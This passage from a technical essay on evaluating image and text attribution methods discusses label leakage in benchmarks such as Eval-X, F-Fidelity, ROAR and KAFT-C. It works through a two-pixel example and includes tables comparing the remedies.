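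Random masks do not stop an explanation from revealing the class through its choice of visible values. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrated this on film reviews by building explanations from words associated with the predicted label, without examining how the model had used them. With only ten words per review, Eval-X reached 83.7% accuracy, high enough for these explanations to pass as genuine. Random masking could not have prevented this because Eval-X relied on the words themselves.

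The leak is similar to the one in Jethani and colleagues' hospital notes. Their limit on explanations made without the true label also applies here, so on average the chosen words cannot predict that label better than the whole review does.

*F-Fidelity* fine-tunes the explained classifier once, on images with up to a fraction β of their pixels randomly deleted, then uses it to test every attribution method. Each test deletes a random subset of the highest-ranked pixels, but never more than a fraction β of the image. For example, if an image has 1,000 pixels and β = 0.1, a test that would have deleted 250 of the 500 highest-ranked pixels deletes only 100. This cap, which Eval-X lacks, keeps the test images similar to those used for fine-tuning.

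The paper tested this on attributions to which it had added increasing amounts of random noise, so their relative quality was known. The more noise an attribution contains, the less its deletions should reduce accuracy, so the correlation between noise and accuracy loss should be −1. The table compares F-Fidelity with ROAR, deletion in the original classifier, and R-Fidelity. Like F-Fidelity, R-Fidelity deletes a random part of the top-ranked pixels, but it does not fine-tune the classifier. GradCAM is an attribution method that produces coarse, smooth maps.

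| Attribution and dataset | Original classifier | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GradCAM, CIFAR-100 | +0.81 | +0.99 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GradCAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | +0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For GradCAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the attributions almost exactly backwards. The bias towards smooth masks that Song and colleagues found cannot explain this, since it would favour the less noisy attributions. A leak could explain it if the original GradCAM masks reveal more about the class than the noisy ones, but the experiment did not measure leakage, and the paper also suggests that some of ROAR's retraining may have failed to converge. R-Fidelity matched F-Fidelity in three of the four cases, so most of the improvement seems to come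 from deleting only part of the top-ranked pixels rather than from fine-tuning on random masks.

### Why random training is not enough for shifts

The obvious equivalent for attribution shifts is to train a classifier on images shifted by vectors unrelated to their class, then test it on images shifted by their own attributions. This would prevent the classifier from learning to treat the mark as a sign of the class, but it could learn to use the mark to undo the shift.

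In the two-pixel example, suppose a coin toss decides whether we add (1, 0.1) to a training image or subtract it. The best classifier infers the result of the toss from x₂ and corrects x₁. If we then subtract the attribution y·(1, 0.1) from each test image, x₁ alone no longer reveals anything about the class. But the same classifier is right about 95.5% of the time, so by this measure a perfect attribution would appear to have removed almost nothing.

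Choosing the two parts of the vector independently would solve this problem. If separate coin tosses determine the shifts in x₁ and x₂, then x₂ carries no information about the shift in x₁. The classifier learns to ignore x₂, and its accuracy on the test images falls to 50%. For photographs, an evaluator could train on shifts that combine the tangent part of one image's attribution with the off-manifold part of another's. Unlike tangent projection, this would leave the tested attribution intact, but both methods require an estimate of the tangent space.

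### Fine-tuning only the last layer

Cai and colleagues limit how far the classifier can adapt to the altered images. Their method, KAFT-C, keeps the highest-ranked pixels of each image and freezes the explained network except for its last layer, which converts internal features into class scores. They fine-tune that layer on 10% of the training images for 10% of the usual number of passes through the data. This is about 100 times faster than full keep-and-retrain and requires attributions for only those images.

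Freezing the hidden layers can greatly reduce a leak. In the two-pixel example, the first model computes a single feature, x₁ + 0.1·x₂. A new last layer can only rescale this feature or change its threshold, so its best accuracy after a shift of strength 1 is 50.8%. A fully retrained model reaches 97.7%, because it can give x₂ a much larger weight.

The protection fails if the network has a second feature, such as x₁ − 0.1·x₂. The last layer can then subtract one feature from the other to recover x₂, which returns the accuracy to 97.7%. Deep networks typically have hundreds of features before the last layer, so freezing the earlier layers limits a leak but cannot rule it out. After pixel deletion, features that respond to edges could reveal the outline of the deleted area. As in keep-and-retrain, any such leak would improve an attribution's score.

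Needing less computation allowed Cai and colleagues to test attributions on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, methods that use a baseline generally did best. With SwinT, a transformer, Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. One explanation they give is that the effects of different inputs can cancel along the straight path the method uses. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², the output stays at zero along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both inputs get a score of zero even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points along the path restored the method's performance. This suggests that the frozen network could use the kept pixels, and that the failure came from the attribution rather than the test.

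### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | What it preserves | What can still leak or distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion projection | A diffusion model and retraining for each attribution | The explained model and most of the picture | Long or smooth marks |
| FUD | A diffusion model and a few seconds per image | The kept pixels and the original classifier | No learned mark, but adversarial changes in the filled pixels |
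| Tangent projection | An estimate of the tangent space | The explained model and the tangent part of the attribution | Errors in the estimate and departures due to curvature |
| Robust model | Robust training of the explained model | The whole attribution | A shorter off-manifold mark |
| Eval-X and F-Fidelity | One round of training on random masks | The ranking of the pixels | The choice of visible values |
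| KAFT-C | Brief fine-tuning for each attribution | The hidden layers of the explained model | Any mark that the frozen features detect |

Diffusion projection, tangent projection and robust models act only on the off-manifold component, so the tangent part of an attribution can still leak the true label. Evaluators should therefore compute attributions for the predicted label whichever remedy they choose.
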